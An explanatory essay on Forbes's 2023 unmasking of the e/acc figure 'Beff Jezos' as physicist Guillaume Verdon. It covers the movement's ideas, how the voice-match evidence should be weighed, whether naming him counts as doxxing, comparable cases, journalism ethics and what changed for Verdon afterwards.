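# Emily Baker-White's Forbes reporting on effective accelerationism and the identity of "Beff Jezos"

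## Who was "Beff Jezos", and how did Forbes identify him?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its followers believe that artificial intelligence and other technologies should advance as fast as possible. The most prominent of them posted from the account @BasedBeffJezos as "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. On 1 December 2023, Emily Baker-White identified him in a Forbes article as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since founded an AI hardware company called Extropic. Baker-White is a Forbes technology reporter and former criminal defender whose coverage of TikTok has won awards, according to Penguin Random House's author page, *Emily Baker-White*.

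Beff Jezos was a pseudonym that Verdon used consistently, so unlike anonymous posts, his built a reputation under one name. He had kept that reputation separate from his scientific one and did not want anyone to connect the two. Many readers, including some of his opponents, called the article doxxing, which means publishing identifying information about someone without their consent, though people disagree about whether a name alone counts.

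The description below is based on other people's accounts of the Forbes article, not on the article itself. The most detailed account is also one of the angriest.

### What effective accelerationists believe

Four weeks after the article, Verdon gave a long interview to the podcaster Lex Fridman. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* is the fullest source for Verdon's side of the story. Towards the end of his time at Alphabet, Google's parent company, he opened an account under a false name to try out ideas without having to answer for them. He said he had come to feel that limits on what he could say were limiting what he could think. He also thought pessimism about the future was spreading online because algorithms amplified it, and he wanted to engineer an optimism that would spread the same way.

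Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 in a tweet that he later conceded was a bit of a "shitpost", Nadia Asparouhova reported in *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The movement's main texts on Substack date back to July 2022, according to Michelle Santiago Cortés in *E/acc rising*. Verdon wrote the manifesto with a co-founder who posts as @bayeslord. He told Fridman that the co-founder was "still anonymous, luckily and hopefully forever".

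The argument behind the memes starts with thermodynamics. In a closed system, entropy (loosely, disorder) tends to rise, and free energy, the energy that can still do useful work, tends to decrease. A living thing can stay highly ordered for years despite this because it takes in free energy as food and gives off heat, which raises the entropy around it faster than a rock of the same mass would. Verdon favours a theory from the physicist Jeremy England that life emerged because of this property. He told Fridman that arrangements of matter that are better at capturing energy and shedding heat are exponentially more likely to form, so the universe tends to produce life and then more of it. He extends the idea to companies, markets and governments, which in his view also adapt and grow, provided nobody suppresses the variety they need to adapt.

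So far these are claims about what tends to happen. E/acc adds that people ought to help it happen, and Mother Jones (2024) objected that this is the naturalistic fallacy, the error of inferring what ought to be from what is. Plenty of natural human behaviour is vile. A process guaranteed by physics also should not need advocates. Verdon replies that beliefs about the future are "hyperstitious", meaning that holding them makes them more likely to come true, so a civilisation that expects decline will tend to get it. But if beliefs can change the outcome, then physics does not guarantee growth, contrary to what the slogans imply.

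The manifesto's other main claim is that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms if it is to spread to the stars, and it states that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". It tells readers not to worry about machines that are clever but feel nothing, because conscious minds would outcompete them. Readers quoted these passages at length in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023). Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears that advanced AI could kill everyone, believes that Jezos considers human extinction acceptable and would say so himself. One commenter passed on a friend's rebuttal that Jezos trusts markets to keep AI from wiping people out and thinks a world with less consciousness would be worse. Mowshowitz cites surveys in which perhaps 15% of those who use the e/acc label endorse the extreme position.

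That disagreement contributes to the quarrel with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. The name e/acc mocks EA. In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres wrote that the camps differ mainly in how they rate the existential risk from AI, the danger to humanity's survival. Accelerationists think it is very low or nonexistent. Verdon told Fridman that some proposed rules might serve "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape regulation to suit themselves, and that talk of doom might help them do it. His followers call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. But the founders do not reject all safety work. Asparouhova quotes @bayeslord praising alignment research, which aims to make AI systems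 do what people want, as valuable "reliability engineering".

By late 2023 the label had spread well beyond its founders. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has backed dozens of AI companies, and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, both had "e/acc" on their Twitter profiles. In September Tan co-hosted a panel at which Jezos appeared on screen as a muscular, bare-chested avatar, Mother Jones reported. Andreessen published a 5,000-word techno-optimist manifesto in October, and once described Jezos as a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Kevin Roose's *The Automation Race*, first published in the New York Times, opens with a November accelerationist party where hundreds of people packed a San Francisco nightclub and the musician Grimes played a set.

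A pronatalist campaigner who was looking for allies told The Independent that e/acc did not seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations. But the timing gave the movement an audience, because OpenAI had ousted and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, less than two weeks before the Forbes article. People on both sides of the argument over AI speculated that the dispute had been about safety.

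### What Forbes published

The longest account of the article comes from Mike Solana's angry piece, *Thot Police*. Solana runs Pirate Wires, a technology newsletter sympathetic to the people Baker-White was writing about, so his direct quotations are safer to rely on than his paraphrases.

As Solana quotes her, Baker-White presented Jezos as a "provocative" figure who led a movement sweeping Silicon Valley and advocated "unfettered, technology-crazed capitalism". She described e/acc's core belief as the idea that advances in technology alone can solve social problems, without "messy human deliberation". She mentioned the e/acc shirts and hats, the party with Grimes, and the interest of Tan and Andreessen. Solana thought this portrayal was absurdly overwrought. He saw e/acc as a funny, pro-technology meme and "not even a movement".

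Mowshowitz's agreement with Baker-White's description is more useful evidence because he condemned Forbes for publishing the name. He thinks Jezos really does put growth, technology and capitalism ahead of nearly everything else, and that people do not write several manifestos for a mere meme. It is less clear how far Jezos led the movement. An e/acc wiki quoted by The Independent calls him "the primary leader of the leaderless movement", while Fortune (2023) calls him one of its leaders.

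The article seems to have been fairly mild about Verdon himself. He told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian", and that the intensity of the Jezos persona was "what gets algorithmically amplified". Deana, in *e/acc memelord Beff Jezos, doxxed*, an item in the Boys Club newsletter, thought he seemed to be in on the joke. She also noted that Verdon had funded Extropic with profits from NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, and that its investors included the newsletter writer Packy McCormick and Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur trying to avoid aging. Extropic was still in stealth and had not told the public what it was building or who ran it, so the article exposed Verdon's links to both the company and the account.

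Baker-White also quoted critics of the movement. Solana lists a Stanford professor with a background in English and communications, a scholar of accelerationism at the University of Chichester, and an anonymous venture capitalist who apparently just found Jezos annoying. He mocks their credentials and wrongly calls Chichester "not a real school". His better complaint is that they doubted whether technology could solve important problems but never said which problems they meant.

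The passage that angered Solana most concerned Nick Land, a British philosopher. Baker-White credited Land with popularising "hyperstition", and added that others had discredited him for embracing racism and the alt-right. Solana took this as a hint that Jezos was some sort of Nazi. Land and e/acc do have an intellectual connection. Verdon used the word "hyperstition" when he spoke to Fridman, Andreessen's manifesto names Land as a patron saint, and Mother Jones reported that Land had tweeted "I like e/acc" in August 2023. But a shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared politics, and Solana says that none of Jezos's posts support the charge of racism. The other accounts of the article don't cite such a post either.

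Forbes said it printed the name because Jezos's influence was growing, which made identifying him in the public interest. Solana says he reviewed emails of Baker-White's that show she reached this position in conversation with her editors.

He is also the best source on who did what. He treats Baker-White as the reporter and writer throughout, and says that Alex Konrad, another technology journalist at Forbes, "contributed to the piece" and later defended it on X (formerly Twitter). He does not say what Konrad contributed, or how much. On this evidence, Baker-White reported and wrote the article with help from Konrad, and their editors shared in the decision to publish it.

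### How the reporters reached the name

Several commentators believed that Forbes had identified Jezos by his voice. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305*, wrote that Forbes "caught Jezos by applying voice recognition software to his podcast appearances". Mowshowitz wrote that Forbes had used voice matching software. Fridman suggested to Verdon that the match had come primarily from audio, with the reporters comparing Verdon's public talks to his voice on X Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms.

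Forbes described a different order of events, according to commentators at the time. Its reporters first linked Jezos to Verdon by matching details that Jezos had revealed about himself to public facts about Verdon. In this account, the voice analysis confirmed a name Forbes already had. Catalin Grigoras, director of the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, did the analysis by comparing recordings of Jezos with talks Verdon had given.

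This version is more plausible because comparing two voices requires two recordings, and nobody would have looked for Verdon's old physics talks without already suspecting him. Software can in principle search a large library of voices for a match, but there is no account of Forbes doing that. So "caught" seems wrong, and Deana's phrase "voice forensics and web sleuthing" is closer if the order is reversed. However, the order of events comes from Forbes itself, which might well have described its work the same way if it had started from a private tip. Commentators also didn't report which biographical details identified Verdon.

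When Fridman raised the audio, Verdon said the reporters had also "scraped SEC filings" and looked at his private Facebook account. He is the only source for both claims, and he did not explain how the reporters had got into the account or how he knew. Startups that raise money privately often file a short notice naming their executives and directors with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Such a notice could have tied Verdon to Extropic, but not to Beff Jezos.

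### The voice comparison

Commentators reported that Grigoras found the speaker in one recording of Jezos was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than any other person. A comparison of this kind normally produces a narrower result, a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if two recordings share a speaker than if they do not.

Language Log's *Deep fake audio*, which concerns an unrelated recording, includes an expert's description of one current way to calculate the likelihood ratio. A program trained on the speech of many known people turns each voice into a list of 1,024 numbers. A statistical model then compares the two lists, using what it has learned about how much one person's voice varies between recordings and how much different people's voices differ, and computes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is unclear whether Grigoras used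 this method.

Calculating the chance that Verdon was the speaker from the likelihood ratio also requires an estimate of how likely that was before anyone listened to the audio. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds.

In an invented example, the ratio is 1,000 and any of a million people could equally well be the speaker. The odds on the suspect start at 1 to 999,999, and multiplying by 1,000 brings them to about 1 to 1,000, a probability of roughly 0.1%. The probability is this low because, if one voice in a thousand would fit this well by chance, about a thousand of the million would fit, and the suspect is only one of them. If other clues had already left just ten candidates, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and the same ratio would raise them to 1,000 to 9, a probability of about 99%.

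Forbes's figure is far larger than 1,000, so it remains strong evidence with more candidates. If it is a true likelihood ratio, then with a million equally likely candidates (again an invented number) it gives about a 75% probability that the match is correct. With a hundred million the probability is about 3%, and with ten there is no practical doubt. The order of the steps matters a lot because the biographical clues first narrowed the candidates, after which a strong voice match could be close to decisive. If Forbes had instead searched the internet for a similar voice, the same figure would have been much weaker evidence.

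The published wording blurred this distinction. Saying that Verdon was that many times more likely than anyone else to be the speaker is a claim about who was speaking, which audio alone cannot support. Lawyers call this error the prosecutor's fallacy. It may have arisen at the laboratory or when the result was written up.

The number is also less reliable than a seven-digit figure may appear. It depends on which voices the examiner uses as the alternative to Verdon's. If the other candidates were all Canadian men of about thirty with physics doctorates, they would probably sound more like Verdon than the general public does, and the ratio would fall. Differences in recording quality between an online chat and a lecture hall can also distort the result. The figure comes from one recording of Jezos, and commentators did not report how any others scored.

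### The approach to Verdon

Verdon described the final days on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A first reporter got in touch on "the Thursday", presumably 30 November, but didn't have all the pieces. The journalists then compared notes across their organisation and had "way too much". They also contacted Extropic's investors, who messaged him that the story was going to come out and asked what he planned to do. He found this "pretty scary", since investors are the nearest thing a startup founder has to a boss. He was most worried when he heard the words "public interest". He had just reached 50,000 followers, and he doubted that this justified making his name public.

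Verdon is the only source for the Thursday contact, the pooled notes and the messages to investors. None of these claims is unlikely, and reporters often call a startup's backers to check a story. But he was speaking a month later as the aggrieved party, and he can only have known secondhand how the journalists combined their notes. The public-interest justification has better support, because Solana describes the emails.

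Verdon then confirmed that he was Jezos. He gave Forbes an interview, acknowledged the account on X, and the next day posted a photograph of himself there under his real name. He told Fridman that he had wanted to get in front of the story for his company's sake, and that he went public because "they had me cornered". Solana wrote that Verdon had granted the interview under "extreme emotional duress" and should have refused it, since without him Baker-White would have had an unverified name and little else.

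That probably overstates what Verdon could have achieved by staying silent. Forbes already had the biographical match and the voice comparison, and if Verdon remembers his investors' message correctly, they expected Forbes to publish whatever he did. Mowshowitz thought that owning the name was "totally the right strategic play". Verdon's public statement that he was Beff Jezos also settled the factual question, so nobody needed Grigoras's number to believe it.

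## Was Forbes right to publish the name?

After Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos, people argued about whether Forbes should have named him. Many critics called the article doxxing and thought that was enough to condemn it, but a reader could think that Forbes had good reason to dox Verdon, or that naming him was wrong even if it wasn't doxxing.

### Does a name count as doxxing?

Forbes rejected the word "doxxing" in the article itself, according to commentators. It argued that doxxing is a kind of harassment, the malicious release of private information such as an address or phone number, and that naming the person behind a well-known account is something else. This narrow definition has support outside Forbes. Mathew Ingram of the Columbia Journalism Review wrote in CJR's *Should The Daily Beast have exposed the man behind ‘drunk Pelosi’ video?* (2019), about an earlier case, that the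 term usually refers to publishing contact information. Even Fridman, a sympathetic interviewer, told Verdon he had thought doxxing meant finding out where someone lives.

The philosopher David Douglas, in *Doxing* (2016), defines it more broadly, as a third party deliberately releasing someone's personal information onto the internet, often, but not necessarily, with malice. The word comes from 1990s hackers, who took revenge on people by "dropping dox", or documents, that revealed their identities. Douglas distinguishes between revealing who an anonymous person is, where someone can be found, and intimate details that discredit them. Forbes doxxed Verdon on this definition, because it revealed who he was. A name also makes an address much easier to find, which is a fair reason to use the same word for revealing either.

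Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, takes a position in between. The definition in its *Doxing* includes exposing someone's identity, but only with the intent of causing harm. Whether Forbes doxxed Verdon would then depend on whether Baker-White and her editors meant to harm him, which outsiders can't easily know. Fortune avoided choosing between the terms and wrote of Forbes "identifying (or 'doxing')" him.

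A user on X proposed a community note, a comment that X attaches to a post if enough contributors rate it helpful. The user accused Forbes of doxxing in the broad sense, and added that most people consider this unethical and that it is sometimes criminal (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note*, 2023). One contributor rated an earlier note with the same wording helpful (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note Rating*, 2023). But the later note still needed more ratings about four hours after the user submitted it, so X may never have shown it to ordinary readers.

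The note defined doxxing broadly enough to cover publishing any name, then condemned it as though every case were as bad as publishing a home address. Douglas uses a similarly broad definition but thinks some doxxing is justified, such as naming a con artist who uses a false name to take people's money. *Doxxing*, a later review of the research, includes the public interest among seven possible motives. The narrow definition doesn't settle whether publishing a name is right either, because a reporter who names a dissident blogger in a dictatorship may get them imprisoned without publishing an address.

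Solana agrees that the definition doesn't matter, although he thinks the broad one is obviously correct. He says journalists argue about the word to avoid the question of whether people have a right to speak anonymously in public.

### The case against publishing

Solana thought Verdon, who had an early-stage startup and 50,000 followers on one account, was too unimportant to expose. Solana believed the article's real targets were Garry Tan and Marc Andreessen, who were far more powerful and already used their own names. Baker-White could presumably have written about their enthusiasm for e/acc without saying who Jezos was.

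Verdon's own account makes him sound less marginal. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that many executives at AI companies "really cared" what his community thought about any move they might make. He may have been exaggerating, but if he was right, he had some influence over an important industry, which makes it harder to argue that nobody had a legitimate interest in knowing who he was.

Solana's complaint that the article hinted at racism without evidence is mainly about fairness, but it also bears on whether Forbes should have published the name. An insinuation about a cartoonish account does little damage to the person running it until that person's legal name appears next to it, where investors, future employers and relatives can find it with a search. Solana worried that the insinuation might get Verdon fired. Since Verdon ran his own company, the more realistic danger was that investors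 would lose confidence in him.

Solana's most general objection is that naming Verdon was meant to warn other anonymous posters that journalists would expose them too if they supported men like Tan and Andreessen, however little money or power they had. He offers no evidence that Baker-White intended this, and the emails he describes show only that she and her editors discussed the public interest. But whatever she intended, the article could discourage people who write under pseudonyms, because they could conclude that a reporter may name them if they become popular enough.

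Verdon made a similar argument in his interview with Fridman. If journalists expose everyone who gains a certain amount of influence, he said, then established institutions can put pressure on anybody who starts a movement against them. He thought AI companies would now know how to silence him. He had also wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job or scientific record. He enjoyed building a following from nothing, which he compared to restarting a video game he already knew how to beat.

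Some of this applies to pseudonyms in general. Marc Hochstein, executive editor of the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, argued in 2020 that newspapers used to insist on real names so that people would answer for what they said, but that a lasting pseudonym can do the same because its owner has a reputation to lose. He would publish a name only if the public had a compelling interest in it, as with a proven scammer, and said "human interest" was not enough. Solana adds that the American founders did much of their political arguing under pseudonyms. He concedes that real names would help with bots and foreign agents, but thinks the people who would gain most from banning anonymity already have power.

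These arguments persuaded people who had no sympathy for e/acc. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he disagreed with Jezos on the issues but that doxxing wasn't acceptable. He blocked Baker-White on X, said he would avoid linking to Forbes for at least a year, and promised never to give a Forbes journalist an interview. In the same item he complained that accelerationists fail to present real arguments or respond to critics.

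Zvi Mowshowitz told journalists not to dox people even if they believe those people's policies will kill everyone on Earth, which is roughly what he believes about Jezos's. He saw nothing wrong with building a reputation under a pseudonym. He was annoyed that Forbes wouldn't admit to doxxing, but thought Baker-White had described Verdon's views fairly. Solana combines his complaints about the portrayal and the naming. They are independent, as Mowshowitz's view illustrates, because the article could be accurate about e/acc and still wrong to include the name.

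### The case for publishing

Forbes had pointed to Jezos's growing influence, but few people have publicly defended its decision. Solana reports that Alex Konrad defended the article on X, but doesn't repeat his arguments. He says that neither Konrad nor Baker-White had replied to his request for comment, but that Baker-White reshared a post by the journalist William Tuton, who argued that Verdon was happily complicit in his own unmasking.

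Tuton's argument is weak. Verdon gave the interview after learning that Forbes planned to publish, and cooperating at that stage isn't the same as consenting. He may have just wanted the story to include his side.

Mowshowitz wrote within a week of the article that he had yet to see anyone defend the decision. Konrad, who had worked on the article, had already done so by 2 December. Tuton had at least taken Forbes's side, but the part of Tuton's post that Solana describes was about Verdon's cooperation, not the public's need for his name. So Mowshowitz was wrong if he meant that nobody had defended Forbes, but close to right if he meant that nobody independent had. He was also describing only the people he had seen, many of whom worked in technology or wrote about it.

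The general case for this kind of reporting is older and better developed. A writer in the New Statesman (2022) conceded that publishing a name could technically count as doxxing, but argued that journalists are simply reporting when they identify who runs a politically powerful account or a potentially lucrative business. On this view, people who gain real influence can't expect everyone to keep treating them as private individuals.

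Douglas sets a stricter test. He draws on the philosopher Sissela Bok, who held that the public has a legitimate interest in matters that might affect its welfare, but that curiosity alone doesn't override someone's privacy. Douglas puts the burden of proof on the publisher, who should reveal only what is needed to establish wrongdoing. He sees little public benefit in naming Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. Anyone can inspect Bitcoin's design and code, so the inventor's name would mostly satisfy curiosity. The same reasoning weighs against naming Verdon, since anyone could read the e/acc manifesto and judge it without knowing who wrote it. Douglas also warns that if reporters can expose people for controversial views, they can intimidate those people and use the public interest as an excuse.

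But Douglas allows for exposing hidden interests. Drug companies sometimes design and run a study, then put the names of seemingly independent researchers on it. He thinks the public should know when this happens, because readers would trust the study less if they knew who had produced it.

Verdon's situation was similar in one respect. As Jezos, he argued that some proposals to regulate AI would mostly help established companies, while he was building Extropic, which would presumably benefit from faster AI development and lighter rules. Readers of the account couldn't weigh that interest or see who had invested in Extropic. Hochstein's point about reputation doesn't solve this problem, because a pseudonymous writer can be consistent and honest for years without revealing what they stand to gain.

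The comparison with drug companies is imperfect because Jezos was openly partisan, and few readers would have been shocked to learn that he worked in AI. Forbes could also have reported that he ran an AI hardware startup without naming him or the company, although readers would then have had to take the reporters' word for everything else. Commentators quote Forbes as citing his influence, not a conflict of interest, as its reason for naming him.

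One segment of Upstream's *E36* (2023), a podcast episode from the week after the article, was about why journalists should get to decide who stays anonymous. Douglas's partial answer is that journalists usually publish under their own names and have editors, so people can hold them responsible. He admits that this arrangement is unequal, because most private individuals can't afford a legal fight with a media company.

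### Three earlier cases

Alexander had been through this himself. In June 2020 a New York Times reporter who was writing about his blog, Slate Star Codex, discovered his surname, and Alexander said the paper insisted on printing it as a matter of policy. He deleted seven years of posts to stop the article. Hochstein wrote that Alexander was alarmed because he was a psychiatrist who didn't want his patients to know much about his life, and because he had received death threats. Someone had also "swatted" one of his regular commenters, making a hoax emergency call to send armed police to the commenter's home. In his farewell post, quoted in Cryptonewz (2020), Alexander said that a user of an anti-psychiatry forum had offered a bounty for information that could bring him down. He published his full name in January 2021, and the Times ran its article the following month.

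In February 2022 Katie Notopoulos of BuzzFeed News used public business records to identify and name the two pseudonymous founders of the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of NFTs depicting cartoon apes. Will Gottsegen, a colleague of Hochstein's, defended her in CoinDesk's *Of Course It’s OK to Out the BAYC Founders*. He accepted that the founders hadn't really done anything wrong, but thought people running a company potentially worth billions were a legitimate subject for reporters. Andreessen's venture capital firm was then in talks to buy a stake in the company.

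The Daily Beast case, from 2019, involved a much less powerful man. Kevin Poulsen identified a day labourer from the Bronx as the original uploader of a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, with the sound slowed to make her seem drunk. CJR reported that the journalist Glenn Greenwald called it "repellent" to use the resources of a major news outlet against someone so obscure. The Daily Beast's editor, Noah Shachtman, replied that the hoax had reached "the highest levels of power", since Rudy Giuliani had tweeted it, and that the man had given an hour-long interview on the record. Others pointed out that the man ran several pages that spread false stories. He said he had only uploaded the video and hadn't made it.

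| Person and outlet | Influence | Money at stake | Risk of harm | Already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander, New York Times | Widely read blog | No major business interest reported | Death threats; effect on his patients | First and middle names |
| Bored Ape founders, BuzzFeed News | Leading NFT brand | Possible $5 billion valuation | Theft or kidnapping, a danger for prominent people in crypto | Company records with a linked address |
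| Pelosi video uploader, Daily Beast | More than 4 million views | No major business interest reported | Insecure work; article mentioned his probation | Name on his websites, according to Shachtman |
| Guillaume Verdon, Forbes | 50,000 followers; some attention from AI executives, by his account | AI startup in stealth | Pressure through his investors | Biographical clues in his own posts |

Verdon most resembles the Bored Ape founders. They were all running companies, and nobody had shown that they had done anything wrong. But people were paying for the founders' product, so customers had an obvious reason to ask who had their money. Jezos was mainly offering ideas, and his company was much smaller, so the case for naming him is weaker. Solana condemned both articles, and said there was "absolutely no reason to dox these guys" about the Bored Ape founders. He thought so even though their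 company might be worth $5 billion, so Verdon's lack of power can't be his whole objection.

The uploader of the Pelosi video had far less power than Verdon, but he had helped deceive millions of people. That gave the Daily Beast a justification for naming him that Forbes lacked for naming Verdon. The Daily Beast's mention of his probation is harder to defend on the same grounds, because it had nothing to do with the video.

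Alexander faced the clearest physical danger of anyone in the table, yet he thought Verdon's case should trouble even the people who had excused the publication of his own name. They had told him he was "asking for it" by revealing his name elsewhere, but he believed Forbes had needed voice recognition to identify Jezos. If Forbes's description of its method is right, Verdon had also left clues. Alexander is still right that Verdon had hidden his name more carefully, so publishing it took away more privacy. That makes the harm greater but doesn't change the public benefit, because if Verdon's business interests mattered to readers, they mattered just as much however well he had hidden them.

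### What a journalism code says about the decision

When Forbes published, the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American professional body, was using its 2014 code of ethics. Under that code, journalists should weigh the public's need for information against the harm of publishing it. They should also recognise that private people have a stronger claim to control what others learn about them than public figures and others who seek "power, influence or attention" do.

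Verdon sought influence and attention as Jezos but wanted neither under his own name. The code doesn't specifically address people with two public identities, but the more natural reading favours Forbes, because the same man was seeking the influence whichever name he used. He therefore has a weaker claim to privacy than an ordinary person, but he does have one. Journalists still have to decide how much the public needs the name, and the code provides no way to weigh that need against a founder's fear of losing his investors.

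The SPJ code also distinguishes being able to get information from being justified in publishing it, so the quality of Forbes's investigation does not justify the article. Forbes did better on openness. Under the code, journalists should explain their ethical choices to their audience, and Forbes gave its reason, though briefly. They should also encourage civil dialogue about their work. Forbes did little for dialogue by ignoring Solana's questions, though his article was not very civil.

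Forbes looks least consistent in its treatment of the venture capitalist whom Baker-White quoted anonymously. Under the SPJ code, reporters should reserve anonymity for sources who may face harm and have information that isn't available elsewhere. An investor might well fear retaliation for criticising a movement that Andreessen liked, but plenty of people were willing to criticise e/acc under their own names. If professional consequences were enough reason to protect the investor, Forbes should have given them some weight for Verdon too.

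The society's members approved a new version of the code in October 2026 with 93% in favour, according to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). Under an August draft, described in Liz Skalka's *Revising the Ethics Code* (CJR, 2026), journalists were to hold people with power accountable and counter the "unfair marginalization" of those with less. Solana and Baker-White could both have cited that line, since they disagreed about whether Verdon was a person with power.

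Forbes's decision is defensible under the code, but Forbes gave a weak reason for it. Fifty thousand followers is a modest audience, and growing influence would justify exposing almost any successful pseudonymous writer. Verdon's undisclosed stake in an AI company was a better reason, because knowing about it helped readers judge his arguments, and that reason wouldn't justify exposing most other pseudonymous writers.

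## What did the article change for Verdon and e/acc?

The article changed a lot for Verdon but probably not much for e/acc, which had rich supporters and prominent critics before most people knew his name. Verdon could no longer keep his two identities separate, but he soon found uses for the attention.

### The weeks after publication

Verdon acknowledged the Beff Jezos account when Forbes published on 1 December 2023, posted his photograph the next day, and within a week was promoting his company, Extropic. His secrecy about the company was partly a habit from X, Alphabet's experimental lab. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that staff there couldn't discuss their projects even with other Google employees. After Forbes linked him to both the account and Extropic, he and his colleagues disclosed that the company existed and named some of its leaders.

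Extropic also announced $14.1 million in seed funding. Data Center Dynamics' *Ex-Alphabet researchers raise $14m for quantum startup Extropic* named Kindred as the lead investor and reported that, according to Verdon, assembly of the hardware had begun. Deep Tech Week's company directory dates the round to December 2023. The Forbes article may have hastened the announcement, but it's unlikely to have produced the funding, because investors usually take weeks or months to agree a round, and Verdon says that reporters contacted his existing investors before the article came out.

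Roose published his New York Times column on e/acc the week after the Forbes article. Verdon declined to be interviewed for it because, as Roose put it, he had had "enough media exposure for one week". But by the end of December he was speaking on podcasts under his own name, and Fridman released their long interview on the 29th. Fridman said he had deliberately interviewed Jeff Bezos and Beff Jezos back to back.

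Verdon was selective about whom he debated. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Verdon refused to debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had offered to stream the debate live without a moderator, and that Verdon had earlier backed out of a debate with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He did debate Connor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company, as promised. ML Street Talk released the recording in early 2024 as *Showdown between e/acc leader and doomer*, billing Leahy as the world's second-most famous AI doomer.

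The debate went better than Mowshowitz had expected. He wrote in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* that the two men had remarkably similar models of how the world works, but that a few differences led them to opposite decisions. Jezos conceded that growth and the capture of free energy were not the only things he valued for their own sake. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that Jezos kept switching between modest claims and much stronger ones, sometimes within minutes.

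After the debate, Jezos accused Leahy on Twitter of calling for violence. Mowshowitz checked the transcript and found that Leahy had been describing the ordinary idea that a state enforces its laws by force. The episode is a small test of the belief that people behave better online under their real names. Verdon's identity was now public, but according to Mowshowitz the account was as hostile as before. Mowshowitz is an opponent, but he had praised Verdon's conduct in the debate.

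Extropic left stealth a second time in March 2024, after the public had learned the previous December who ran the company and who funded it. According to a press release of 15 March, carried by the jobs site Simplify, the company "this week emerged from stealth mode" with the Litepaper, a short technical document explaining what it was trying to build.

### How other journalists used the name

Journalists quickly treated the identification as settled, but they disagreed about what kind of thing Verdon was leading.

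Santiago Cortés cited Forbes and wrote about e/acc mostly as a fashion in online identity. It had at least seven sub-labels, and she quoted a joke calling them "pronouns for tech people". But she also discussed its ideas, which she described as old ones that present capitalism as a force of nature.

Roose admitted that he had first dismissed e/acc as a "fringe novelty". By December he saw it as one side of a quasi-religious split in San Francisco's AI scene. He reported that officials in Washington were warning about its growing influence, and quoted Peter S. Park, an AI researcher at MIT, who called it a "dangerous unaccountable ideology". Roose also quoted remarks about making "engineers and builders" into heroes, from a Twitter audio chat earlier that year. Forbes's identification let him attribute them to Guillaume Verdon, 31, formerly of Google, which would have been impossible a fortnight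 earlier.

Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, briefly mentioned the Forbes article and used Verdon as a commentator on whether billionaires should have so much say over humanity's future in space. A month earlier, a business magazine would have had to attribute his comments to the pseudonym "Beff Jezos". Verdon supported giving billionaires this influence because he thinks people who have allocated capital well have earned the right to allocate more.

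Nadia Asparouhova's essay in The New Atlantis was the most respectful of the four. She presented e/acc as a new technological ideology and a corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley, and cited an informal poll in which followers split about evenly between left and right. A photo caption mentions the Forbes revelation, but the text still calls Jezos "pseudonymous". She had probably written most of the essay before 1 December, which suggests that e/acc was attracting serious essays without help from Forbes.

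### Did Forbes make e/acc famous?

Much of what made e/acc prominent happened before the article. Roose first heard of it about a year before his column. A few months later Andreessen began joining its audio chats, and Sam Altman joked to Jezos that "you cannot out-accelerate me". In October 2023 Andreessen's manifesto named Jezos and @bayeslord as patron saints, and the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein attacked what he called "reactionary futurism". The San Francisco party took place in November, followed by the crisis at OpenAI, which made the speed of AI development front-page news.

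By Verdon's later account, he also had the attention of the movement's most powerful supporter while he was still anonymous. In an interview with The Atlas Society, which promotes the ideas of Ayn Rand, he said that he and Andreessen had corresponded actively for months while Andreessen was writing the manifesto (*Objectively Speaking with Gill Verdon Transcript*, 2025). He also said that e/acc had already split into several branches by the time reporters exposed him, which made it harder to bring down by attacking him.

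The evidence that the article brought Verdon followers is weaker. He recalled that the account had just reached 50,000 followers when Forbes approached him, and Santiago Cortés put the number at 67,100 in her December newsletter. If both numbers are right, the account grew by about a third in a short time. But Verdon's figure is a round number from memory, and an account that had grown so fast in a year might have gained thousands of followers that month anyway.

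A fairer test would compare Jezos's daily follower counts with @bayeslord's. The two shared a movement, a manifesto and the publicity from Andreessen and OpenAI, but only Jezos lost his anonymity. If only his count jumped after 1 December, that would be decent evidence that the Forbes article caused it. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

The Fridman interview is the most likely effect of the article. Jezos had appeared on podcasts before, but Fridman built his introduction around the merger of the two identities, and Verdon could not have discussed his life in physics on camera while hiding his face. The interview reached people who would never have joined a late-night Twitter chat. Forbes mostly raised Verdon's own profile, which he then used to promote e/acc. The movement was already rising, and Roose judged that the unmasking had removed some of its mystique without reducing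 its followers' enthusiasm.

### What Verdon gained and lost

Verdon told Fridman in December 2023 that his two identities had merged "more or less without my consent", and he worried that powerful people now knew where to apply pressure. When he spoke to The Atlas Society in July 2025, he complained mostly about the press. He said that journalists had tied him to movements he had nothing to do with and had published clickbait suggesting that he was building Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. He had been used to advising important people from the background, but suddenly his face was well known and he was getting 100 million views a month.

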